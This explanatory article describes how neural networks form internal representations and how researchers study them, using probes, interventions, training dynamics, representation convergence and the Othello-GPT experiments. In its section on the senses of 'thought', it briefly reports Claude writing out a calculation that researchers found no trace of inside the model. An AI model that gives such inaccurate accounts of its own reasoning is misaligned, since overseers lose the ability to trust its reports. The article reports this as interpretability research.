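# Thoughts in neural networks: what learned internal representations are and how they are studied

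## What an internal representation is, and three things called a network's thoughts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than following rules that somebody wrote for it. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are many programs that label photographs or translate between languages. A network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its answer. Some of these numbers vary in a regular way with things that matter to the task, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or which country a question is about. Researchers call such a pattern an internal representation, and some also call it a thought, often in quotation marks.

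A network learns these representations during training, and engineers choose only its wiring, its data and the measure of success. Researchers therefore have to examine a trained network to find out what it represents, and the branch of AI research that does this is called interpretability. Its findings are about the numbers inside a network and what depends on them. Whether they are also findings about thoughts depends in part on what "thoughts" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

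### Weights, activations and layers

A network consists of simple units, or neurons. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the unit's bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 2 when it receives 3 and 4, because 2·3 − 4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0.

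The weights, including biases, are the numbers that training adjusts in small, repeated steps to reduce the network's error. They stay fixed while the trained network runs. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

Engineers arrange units in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units hidden units, because the training data specify the inputs and the desired outputs but not what the units in the middle should compute. A hidden layer of a thousand units produces a list of a thousand numbers for each input. Researchers treat this list as a vector, a point or an arrow in a space of a thousand dimensions.

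### How a language model gets from text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. For example, after "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce longer text, the model adds a token to the text, takes the result as its new input, and repeats.

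Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token has its own vector. At first, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The rest of the update comes from ordinary hidden units that work on one position at a time.

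Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole model at each position. In real models it has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vector at the last position starts as (1, 0), one layer adds (0.5, 1) and the next adds (−0.5, 1). The sum is now (1, 2). The model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the entries of this sum by the matching entries of the token's stored vector and adding the products. If "be" has the stored vector (2, 1), its score is 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, and if "eat" has (1, 0), its score is 1. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to each score and dividing each result by the total of all the results. If these were the only two tokens, "be" would get about 95 percent and "eat" about 5.

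People who describe what is going on inside a language model have usually looked at its residual stream. The stream is hard to interpret because it is a vector of several thousand numbers with no labels.

### Two networks with the same answers and different insides

We can't tell from the task alone what the hidden units stand for, as a small example shows. The task has two inputs, each either off (0) or on (1), and the network should output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough, and the weights can be set in more than one way.

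One solution, the counting network, computes

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Another, the comparing network, computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Inputs (x1, x2) | Counting network: hidden units | Output | Comparing network: hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

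The output columns are the same, so you can't tell the networks apart by their answers to these four inputs. The hidden columns differ. In the counting network, one unit's activation is the number of inputs that are on, and the other unit becomes active only when both are on. In the comparing network, one unit responds to the left input alone and the other to the right input alone.

The two networks also lose different information. You cannot tell which input was on from the counting network's hidden units, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations. The comparing network's hidden units distinguish those two cases, but their activations are zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

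Either network would satisfy an engineer who asked for "exactly one input is on", so in that limited sense the engineer specified neither solution. But the networks can differ on inputs outside the four cases. Given 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. No one can list all the possible inputs to a language model, so models that agree on every tested input can still work in many different ways internally.

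### Representations and features

An internal representation is a pattern of activation that varies systematically with something and that later computation may use. This is close to the loose usage that Millière and Buckner attribute to machine-learning practitioners, who apply the word to any activation pattern that correlates with some property of the input or mediates between layers. Philosophers tend to require more. On the accounts that Millière and Buckner survey, a genuine representation must also be capable of being wrong, as a map can be wrong about a coastline. The table above does not show that a unit's activation is correct or mistaken about anything, and calling the activation a representation in the loose sense does not settle whether it is.

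A feature is one property that a network represents. Sometimes a single unit tracks a feature, as in the counting network for "both inputs are on". Other features are represented by a combination of units. No single hidden unit of the counting network tracks "exactly one input is on", but the first unit's activation minus twice the second's does. Geometrically, this combination reads the activation vector along the direction (1, −2). In the comparing network, the same property lies along (1, 1). Researchers often assume, with some evidence, that features in large models also each have their own direction in the space of activations.

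Storing properties this way lets a network combine them. Ten on-or-off features give 1,024 possible combinations, and a network may handle a combination that never came up in training. In a review of deep learning for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a network that learns to predict the next word of news stories. It learns very similar vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", and likewise for "Sweden" and "Norway", although no expert specified features for weekdays or Scandinavian countries beforehand.

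### Encoded information and used information

Information is encoded in activations if someone can recover it from them, and it is used if the network's output depends on it. A network can encode information without using it. Suppose the counting network had a third hidden unit that computes ReLU(x1) and connects to the output with a weight of zero. An observer could then tell from the hidden units which input was on, so the network would encode this information, but setting the new unit to 50 would not change the output. By contrast, if both inputs are on, forcing the "both" unit from 1 to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2.

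The same distinction applies to research on language models. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the model encodes the subject's number, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts "singular" or "plural". High accuracy on new sentences shows only that the information can be recovered from the activations. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher has to remove or alter the information and check whether the model makes more verb errors. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022) in which erasing number information impaired the model's subject-verb agreement.

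These two terms make much of the disagreement over what networks "know" easier to follow. Evidence from a probe alone supports only a claim about encoding, however strongly the conclusion is worded.

### From thought vectors to the thoughts of Claude

The habit of calling activations thoughts grew out of a long argument about what thinking is. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the two sides as they see them. Researchers in one AI tradition view step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and build it from hand-designed rules that operate on hand-designed symbolic expressions. Those in the other view learning representations from data as the essence. Hinton, who has worked in the learning tradition for decades, popularised the phrase "thought vector" for what a learning system might have in place of a symbolic expression.

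The phrase had a precise technical meaning in machine translation. LeCun and colleagues describe an "encoder" network that reads an English sentence one word at a time. The final state of its hidden units is a single vector, which they call a good representation of "the thought expressed by the sentence". A "decoder" network starts from that vector and produces the French translation word by word. The method quickly became competitive with the best existing systems. LeCun and colleagues thought this raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbols and rules of inference.

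Their wording is fairly modest. The vector represents a thought that the *sentence* expresses, which one could take to be the writer's thought. Hinton went further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides whose timeline runs to 2017. He wrote that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity and nothing like a symbolic expression, and added, "Sentences are not even the shadows of thoughts." On this view, an activity pattern is a thought rather than a representation of one. Hinton gives no argument for this in the slides. Success at translation supports the weaker claim that a vector can hold enough of a sentence's meaning to rebuild it in another language.

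Transformers have since replaced the encoder and decoder that Hinton had in mind. They keep a vector at every position and update it at every layer, rather than compressing a sentence into one vector, so there is no single vector to call *the* thought. Researchers still use the vocabulary of thought, however. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers found activity for candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit" before Claude began the second line, and they wrote that the model was "thinking" of them. Anthropic put quotation marks around "thinking" in that passage but not around "thoughts" in the title.

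A year later, Anthropic was less guarded, writing in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The post introduced a way to translate activations into English and warned that the translations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) described a small set of word-like patterns. The researchers named this set the J-space and called its contents internal thoughts. One commentator was unimpressed by the phrasing, remarking in *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that it felt as though we had heard the claim several times already.

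Between 2015 and 2026, "thought" went from meaning the thought a sentence expresses to meaning a thought of Claude's. Researchers still measure much the same kind of object, a vector of activations.

### Three senses of the word

Hinton and Anthropic mostly point to a *carried concept*, which is an activation that varies with something, such as the planned word "rabbit", and may affect what comes next. A carried concept need not appear in any text. Someone who says a network has thoughts in this sense is claiming very little beyond what the comparing network already does with two hidden units.

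People also use the word for a model's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it produces before an answer. Anthropic was referring to this in 2025 when it described models that can "think out loud". Written reasoning consists of tokens, so users can read it wherever the developer displays it, and the model takes it as input for everything that follows. It can therefore help cause an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched features that the researchers found inside the model. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the match, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction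 of the computation, even on short prompts.

A thought can also be a *mental state* in the full sense, such as a person's belief that Dallas is in Texas or hope that it will rain. Philosophers call beliefs and hopes propositional attitudes because they are directed at something that can be true or false. A person with such a belief can be mistaken, and will normally draw conclusions from it and act on it. Some philosophers hold that a thinker must also have conscious experience, while others regard that as a separate matter. Anthropic uses the word "thoughts" but said that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences.

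Most of the technical evidence concerns carried concepts. Researchers study how these concepts arise through theory about training and through experiments on small networks whose solutions they can check. Probes and sparse autoencoders both show what activations encode. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Interventions, in which researchers change an activation while the network runs, show what the output depends on. The J-space study also measures carried concepts, but its tests come from research on human consciousness, so it is closer to the question of mental states.

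A model's written reasoning is evidence about the concepts its activations carry only to the extent that someone has compared the text with the activations or tested it in some other way. The same is true of a model's answers about itself and of English that another network produces from the model's activations. None of these methods can establish whether a network has mental states without a philosophical premise about what makes an activation represent something and what else a system needs before it believes what it represents.

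## How training creates representations that no one specified

The training data contain no desired values for hidden units, so the training algorithm has to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to an error and which way it should change. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and today they solve it with an algorithm called backpropagation.

### One step of training

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU units called A and B, and an output unit that adds up what it receives. Both hidden units have an incoming weight of 0.5. A's outgoing weight is 1 and B's is −0.5. If the input is 1, both hidden units have an activation of 0.5, and the output is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−0.5) = 0.25. The desired output is 1.

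A common measure of error is half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, which here is ½·(0.25 − 1)², or about 0.28. Gradient descent calculates how this error would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The error's rate of change with respect to the output is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which is negative because a higher output would reduce the error.

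Backpropagation carries this number backwards along each connection and multiplies it by the connection's weight. A receives −0.75·1 = −0.75, and B receives −0.75·(−0.5) = 0.375. The error would therefore fall if A were more active and B less active. To find how fast the error changes with a weight, the algorithm multiplies the number at the end of the weight's connection by the activation at the start. With a step size of 0.1, A's incoming weight rises to 0.575 and B's falls to 0.4625, while both outgoing weights rise by 0.0375. For the same input, the output is now about 0.38 and the error has fallen to about 0.19.

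Units A and B began with identical activations, and nobody gave either of them a target. They received different updates because their outgoing weights differed. If those weights had been equal too, the two units would have received the same updates forever, which is why training starts from random weights. Over many examples, a hidden unit comes to respond to whatever input pattern helps the later layers reduce the error, regardless of what that pattern means.

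### The family-tree network

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that back-propagation could produce hidden units with recognisable roles. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had units between input and output, but their designers fixed the connections into those units by hand.

One of the 1986 networks had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was mirror-symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, it solved the task with two hidden units, using a method that the researchers had not supplied and that they called elegant. The weights into each hidden unit were in the ratio 1:2:4 on one side of the midpoint, with equal sizes and opposite signs at the mirrored positions on the other. In effect, each unit turned the two halves of the row into binary numbers and subtracted one from the other,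 which gives zero only if the halves mirror each other.

The better-known network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees yield 104 facts, each linking a person to a relative by a relationship. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to produce the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so Colin's input had nothing in common with his sister's or his Italian counterpart's. Signals from these 24 units then passed through a layer of only six hidden units.

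Rumelhart and his co-authors trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it also got the other four right. The weights into the six units showed that one unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appears in the inputs or the outputs. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian had similar hidden activations, and what the network learned about one tree carried over to the other.

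The test was small, with only four held-out facts. The researchers did not specify features for generation and branch of the family, but their setup made the network more likely to learn them. The network had only six units to represent 24 people, so it could not give each person a separate unit. The two family trees had the same shape, so sharing structure between them helped the network. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large.

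### Why some distinctions form before others

We can use backpropagation to explain how a hidden unit can acquire a role, but not to predict which role it will be. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out these roles exactly for deep linear networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Units in these networks only add up their weighted inputs, so extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, and it couldn't learn the "exactly one input is on" task. But extra layers do change how the network learns, because the update to one layer's weights depends on the weights in the next, as it did for A and B.

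Saxe and colleagues use a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A slightly enlarged version of their example shows where the numbers in the theory come from. In this version, all four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that vary with it, and has a strength, *s*, which is larger if the contrast accounts for more of the data. One mode here contrasts animals with plants, involves every property except growing, and has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. Another contrasts the canary with the salmon, involves only flying and swimming, and has a strength of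 1.

Let *a*(*t*) be the amount of a mode that the network has learned by time *t*. It begins at a small value *a*₀ and climbs to *s*:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the timescale and is longer if the learning rate is smaller. With *a*₀ = 0.01, the two modes develop as follows.

| Time, in units of τ | Animals against plants (s = 1.73) | Canary against salmon (s = 1) |
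|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% learned | 1% learned |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 36% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

Both columns trace an S-shaped curve. By the formula, a mode grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ, so it grows slowly while *a* is tiny, speeds up, and slows again as *a* approaches *s*. Learning a mode takes roughly (τ/*s*)·ln(*s*/*a*₀), which is 3.0 for the stronger mode and 4.6 for the weaker. The staggered order comes from the network's depth. With no hidden layer, the curves would not be S-shaped, and both modes would be about 63 percent complete at time 1.

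Between the two transitions, the network has grouped the salmon with the animals but has hardly separated it from the canary. Its output for "the salmon flies" therefore rises to about 0.28 at time 2 before falling to 0.02 at time 4, although no training example paired salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them with young children's belief that worms have bones.

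The theory predicts how similar the hidden activations for two items will be, but not their exact values. Rotating all the hidden vectors and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate would leave the outputs unchanged. The random starting weights determine which of these equivalent versions a network ends up with. Animals and plants will differ along some direction in the hidden layer, but that direction can vary between training runs.

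These results assume small starting weights, nearly uncorrelated inputs, and no nonlinear functions such as ReLUs. Language models satisfy at most the first assumption. But Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network learned in the same order, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

### What designers decide, and what "grown, not crafted" gets right

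In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that developers set a large model's basic architecture, the broad type of data it receives, and the high-level training algorithm. The algorithm includes an objective, which for a language model is at first to predict the next token. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding answers they prefer.

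The architecture sets the number and width of the layers, the data determine which regularities the model can learn, and the objective and feedback define what counts as improvement. No one specifies whether the model will have a feature for sarcasm, which layer it will appear in, or which direction in activation space will represent it. Feedback on behaviour doesn't usually specify these things either, because it is based on the model's output, and training adjusts whichever weights contributed to that output.

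This is what people mean when they call AI "grown, not crafted". The phrase is the title of both Chapter 2 of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*. Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with a milder version, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". The slogan describes hidden units correctly, but it doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that anything could form inside a network or that nobody could find out what did.

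The training data limit which representations can form, sometimes tightly. Saxe and colleagues calculate when a deep linear network will learn a category that is buried in noise and that no one told it to find. Suppose the data contain 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and 40 of the items tend to share 40 of the properties. The category's coherence is its signal-to-noise ratio times 40·40/√(1,000·1,600), or about 1.26 times that ratio. If the coherence is no more than 1, the network does not learn the category.

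A developer can examine a network more closely than a gardener can examine a plant, because the developer can read every weight, save copies during training and run the whole process again. Comparing a network to a plant also obscures where the network's structure comes from. A network starts with random numbers rather than a genome, and gets nearly all its structure from data. Amodei groups AI models with snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also argues that science can come to understand intelligence, although the book compares AI today to alchemy rather than chemistry.

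### Networks with named concepts inside

Designers can also specify some hidden units directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks in which one layer has a unit for each concept on a list chosen in advance. In a network that predicts how severe a patient's arthritis is, for example, the first part maps an image to concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second part predicts severity from those concepts alone. People label the training images with the concepts, so these hidden units do have targets. These networks made about as many errors as ordinary ones on the paper's tasks.

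Later reports are less favourable. According to *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy and require expensive labels. Other AI models can supply labels more cheaply, but not always reliably. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) raised a more basic problem. Tracing units' activations back to the input showed that the named concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

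Even a hidden unit with a name and a training target can represent something its designers didn't specify. The labels for the "bone spurs" unit specify when it should be active on the training images, but not which part of the image it should depend on. If something else in the images tends to accompany bone spurs, the unit can match its labels by tracking that instead. The layers before the bottleneck are as unspecified as in any other network. Some versions also train both parts of the network together, so training can change what a concept unit represents to improve the final prediction.

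### Following features through a language model's training

Language models are too complicated for a formula like Saxe and colleagues', but researchers can examine copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models, has 154 public checkpoints per model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features across 32 of them, from the random start to the final step, 143,000.

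Researchers have tracked how features develop during training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that handles many checkpoints at once. It describes each input with one list of active features shared by all the checkpoints, but gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. At checkpoints where a feature is absent, the crosscoder's training shrinks the length of that feature's direction to almost zero. The length at successive checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appeared and how strong it became.

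Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than one percent of the way through training, and then usually lasted. Features that respond to the previous token formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a repeated phrase, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, if the text already contains "Ada Lovelace", these features help the model predict "Lovelace" after a second "Ada".

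More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings' correlation with peak timing was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Around step 1,000, most features also turned sharply, to directions nearly at right angles to their old ones. In the linear theory, a mode grows without changing direction, so the theory doesn't account for this early change in Pythia's features.

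In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features matter for making verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much worse a model would do at a given checkpoint without each feature. The accuracy of a Pythia model with a billion weights rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text and then stayed level, but the features behind its answers kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". At 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion, others for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs.

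In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features specific to one language were replaced by shared ones, although Hindi and Arabic shared less with the other languages. People described the features by looking at the text that activated them most, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. They also warn against assuming that a model's features match human concepts. The change from word endings to grammar is an interpretation of many such descriptions, but the finding that features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off doesn't depend on the descriptions.

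A model's answers can also mislead researchers about when it learned something. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that answers depend on the stored token vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores, and training changes these vectors too. If *h* is the final activation and *w* a token's stored vector, the token's score, *h*·*w*, changes between two checkpoints by

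Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The first term comes from a change in what the model computes, the second from a change in how it converts that into words, and the third from both changes together. At step 1,000, a Pythia model given "The keys to the cabinet" assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When He and colleagues kept the activation from that step but replaced the model's stored vectors with those from the end of training, "are" became more probable than "is". The activation encoded the subject's number before the model could use it to choose the right verb.

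The stored vectors reorganised between about 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through Pythia's training. At roughly two million tokens per step, that falls within the interval in which Bayazit and colleagues saw accuracy jump, so part of the jump may come from the model learning to express information it already encoded. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the stored vectors learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and made little difference to the final error, though they trained each model only once.

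### Do different networks arrive at the same representations?

Because the data constrain which representations form in a network, separate networks may form very similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality that casts them.

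To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues run both on the same items. For each item, they list the *k* items with the most similar activations in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The average of these fractions is the alignment score, from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change which items are nearest to each other, so two networks can score 1 even if they use different directions for everything. The counting and comparing networks would score 0 with *k* = 1, even though they give the same answers. The counting network places (1, 0) nearest to (0, 1), while the comparing network places it nearest to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

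Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

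"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why different networks learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves less choice. Larger networks are more likely to find a good solution if there is one, and training seems to favour simple solutions. These reasons barely apply to a task as small as checking whether exactly one input is on.

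Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised case. It concerns networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Under certain conditions, the similarity between such a network's activation vectors for two observations approaches a constant plus the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every event produced exactly one image and one sentence, and each identified the event, images would occur together as often as the matching sentences. A network trained on the images would then end up with the same similarities as one trained on the sentences.

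Real images and sentences don't identify events in this way. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did produce closer alignment, which supports their account. But the highest score between language and vision models in their main comparison was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. In a test with *k* = 10 and 1,000 items, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so 0.16 would be well above chance even though most neighbours would differ.

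Later papers disagree about how much researchers have established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that similarity measures give inconsistent results and that researchers don't agree on what networks are converging towards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that researchers have hardly tested the idea on networks that predict the effects of actions.

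*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that challenges the hypothesis. On a measure called CKA, which compares all pairwise similarities rather than just the nearest neighbours, language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. The paper also found that trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The comparison shows that a high CKA score is not evidence of learning unless researchers also test untrained networks. But training could erase one kind of similarity while creating another, so the comparison doesn't establish where the 0.612 comes from.

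Some of the similarity may also be due to chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, discusses the technical challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the apparent alignment may reflect the growing number of possible random or spurious correlations, rather than convergence on a shared reality. The critique also describes a more modest form of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Something like this holds for deep linear networks, since two trained on the same data from small random weights learn the same modes. Such convergence would explain why separate networks group things alike, but it leaves open whether either network represents the things themselves or only the statistics of its data.

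## Experiments on small networks whose correct answer is known

When Bayazit and colleagues described the features of a language model, they had to judge from examples what each feature responded to. Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training a small network on a task where the right answers depend on a structure that they know but the training data leave out. For example, the data might be lists of moves in a board game, and the hidden structure might be the position on the board. A researcher who knows the rules can calculate the position after any list of moves, check whether the network's activations encode it, and work out how the network's answers should change if someone altered the encoded position.

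### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which squares.

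Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. It received no information about colours, rules or which squares are adjacent. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on games it had never seen.

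Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2 percent when the same kind of probe was trained on an untrained network. The untrained network is a necessary baseline because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

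Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They changed its activations until the probe reported a different colour for one chosen square. The method resembles backpropagation, but it adjusts an activation vector *x* instead of the weights:

x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x

Here *L* is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several layers, because the layer after an edit partly restored the original colour.

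If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the network's eight most probable moves. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network could not have learned what to play there from examples. The averages for these boards were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

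### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form, although the failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested a complicated, nonlinear one. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for black and white.

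The labels matter because a linear probe can't convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if *m*·*t* = 1 and white if *m*·*t* = −1. A linear probe can read *m* or *t* from the activations, but it can't multiply them. The disc is white when exactly one of the two is −1, so this is the "exactly one input is on" task again, which needs hidden units. Li and colleagues' more complex probes had hidden units, so they could compute the product.

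The relative labels suit the game because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. They also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed "yours" to "mine" by adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for the unedited predictions. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

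The experimenters knew the exact state of the board but still began with the wrong description of how the network represented it. Nobody had specified the categories "mine" and "yours" in training, and Li and colleagues had not looked for them.

### One board or many local rules?

These results don't show how Othello-GPT works out who owns a square. It could use one general method or many narrow rules, such as "if the player has just moved to A4, and B4 is the opponent's and C4 is the player's own, then B4 changes colour". *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, favours the second explanation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite it to support their finding that networks trained on Othello do not rely on the full board when they learn something new.

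Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of more than one mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the layers often produced the correct legal moves before a probe could read the whole board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But edits to the board directions still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. They suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, only some of which involve the board.

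Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board as a basis for further learning. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that two move lists leading to the same board always had the same label. They trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other move lists. They repeated this 100 times with different labels. A network that relied on the board would make the same prediction for lists leading to the same board, and often different predictions for lists leading to different boards.

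The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was worst at telling apart different boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal.

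Another of their tests gives more support to the idea that the transformer represents the board. They trained networks to report whether Black or White had more discs, which also depends on the board. The transformer that had already learned Othello reached 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. Its earlier training must have made some information about the board easier to use, even if it didn't rely on the board when given only 100 examples of an arbitrary label.

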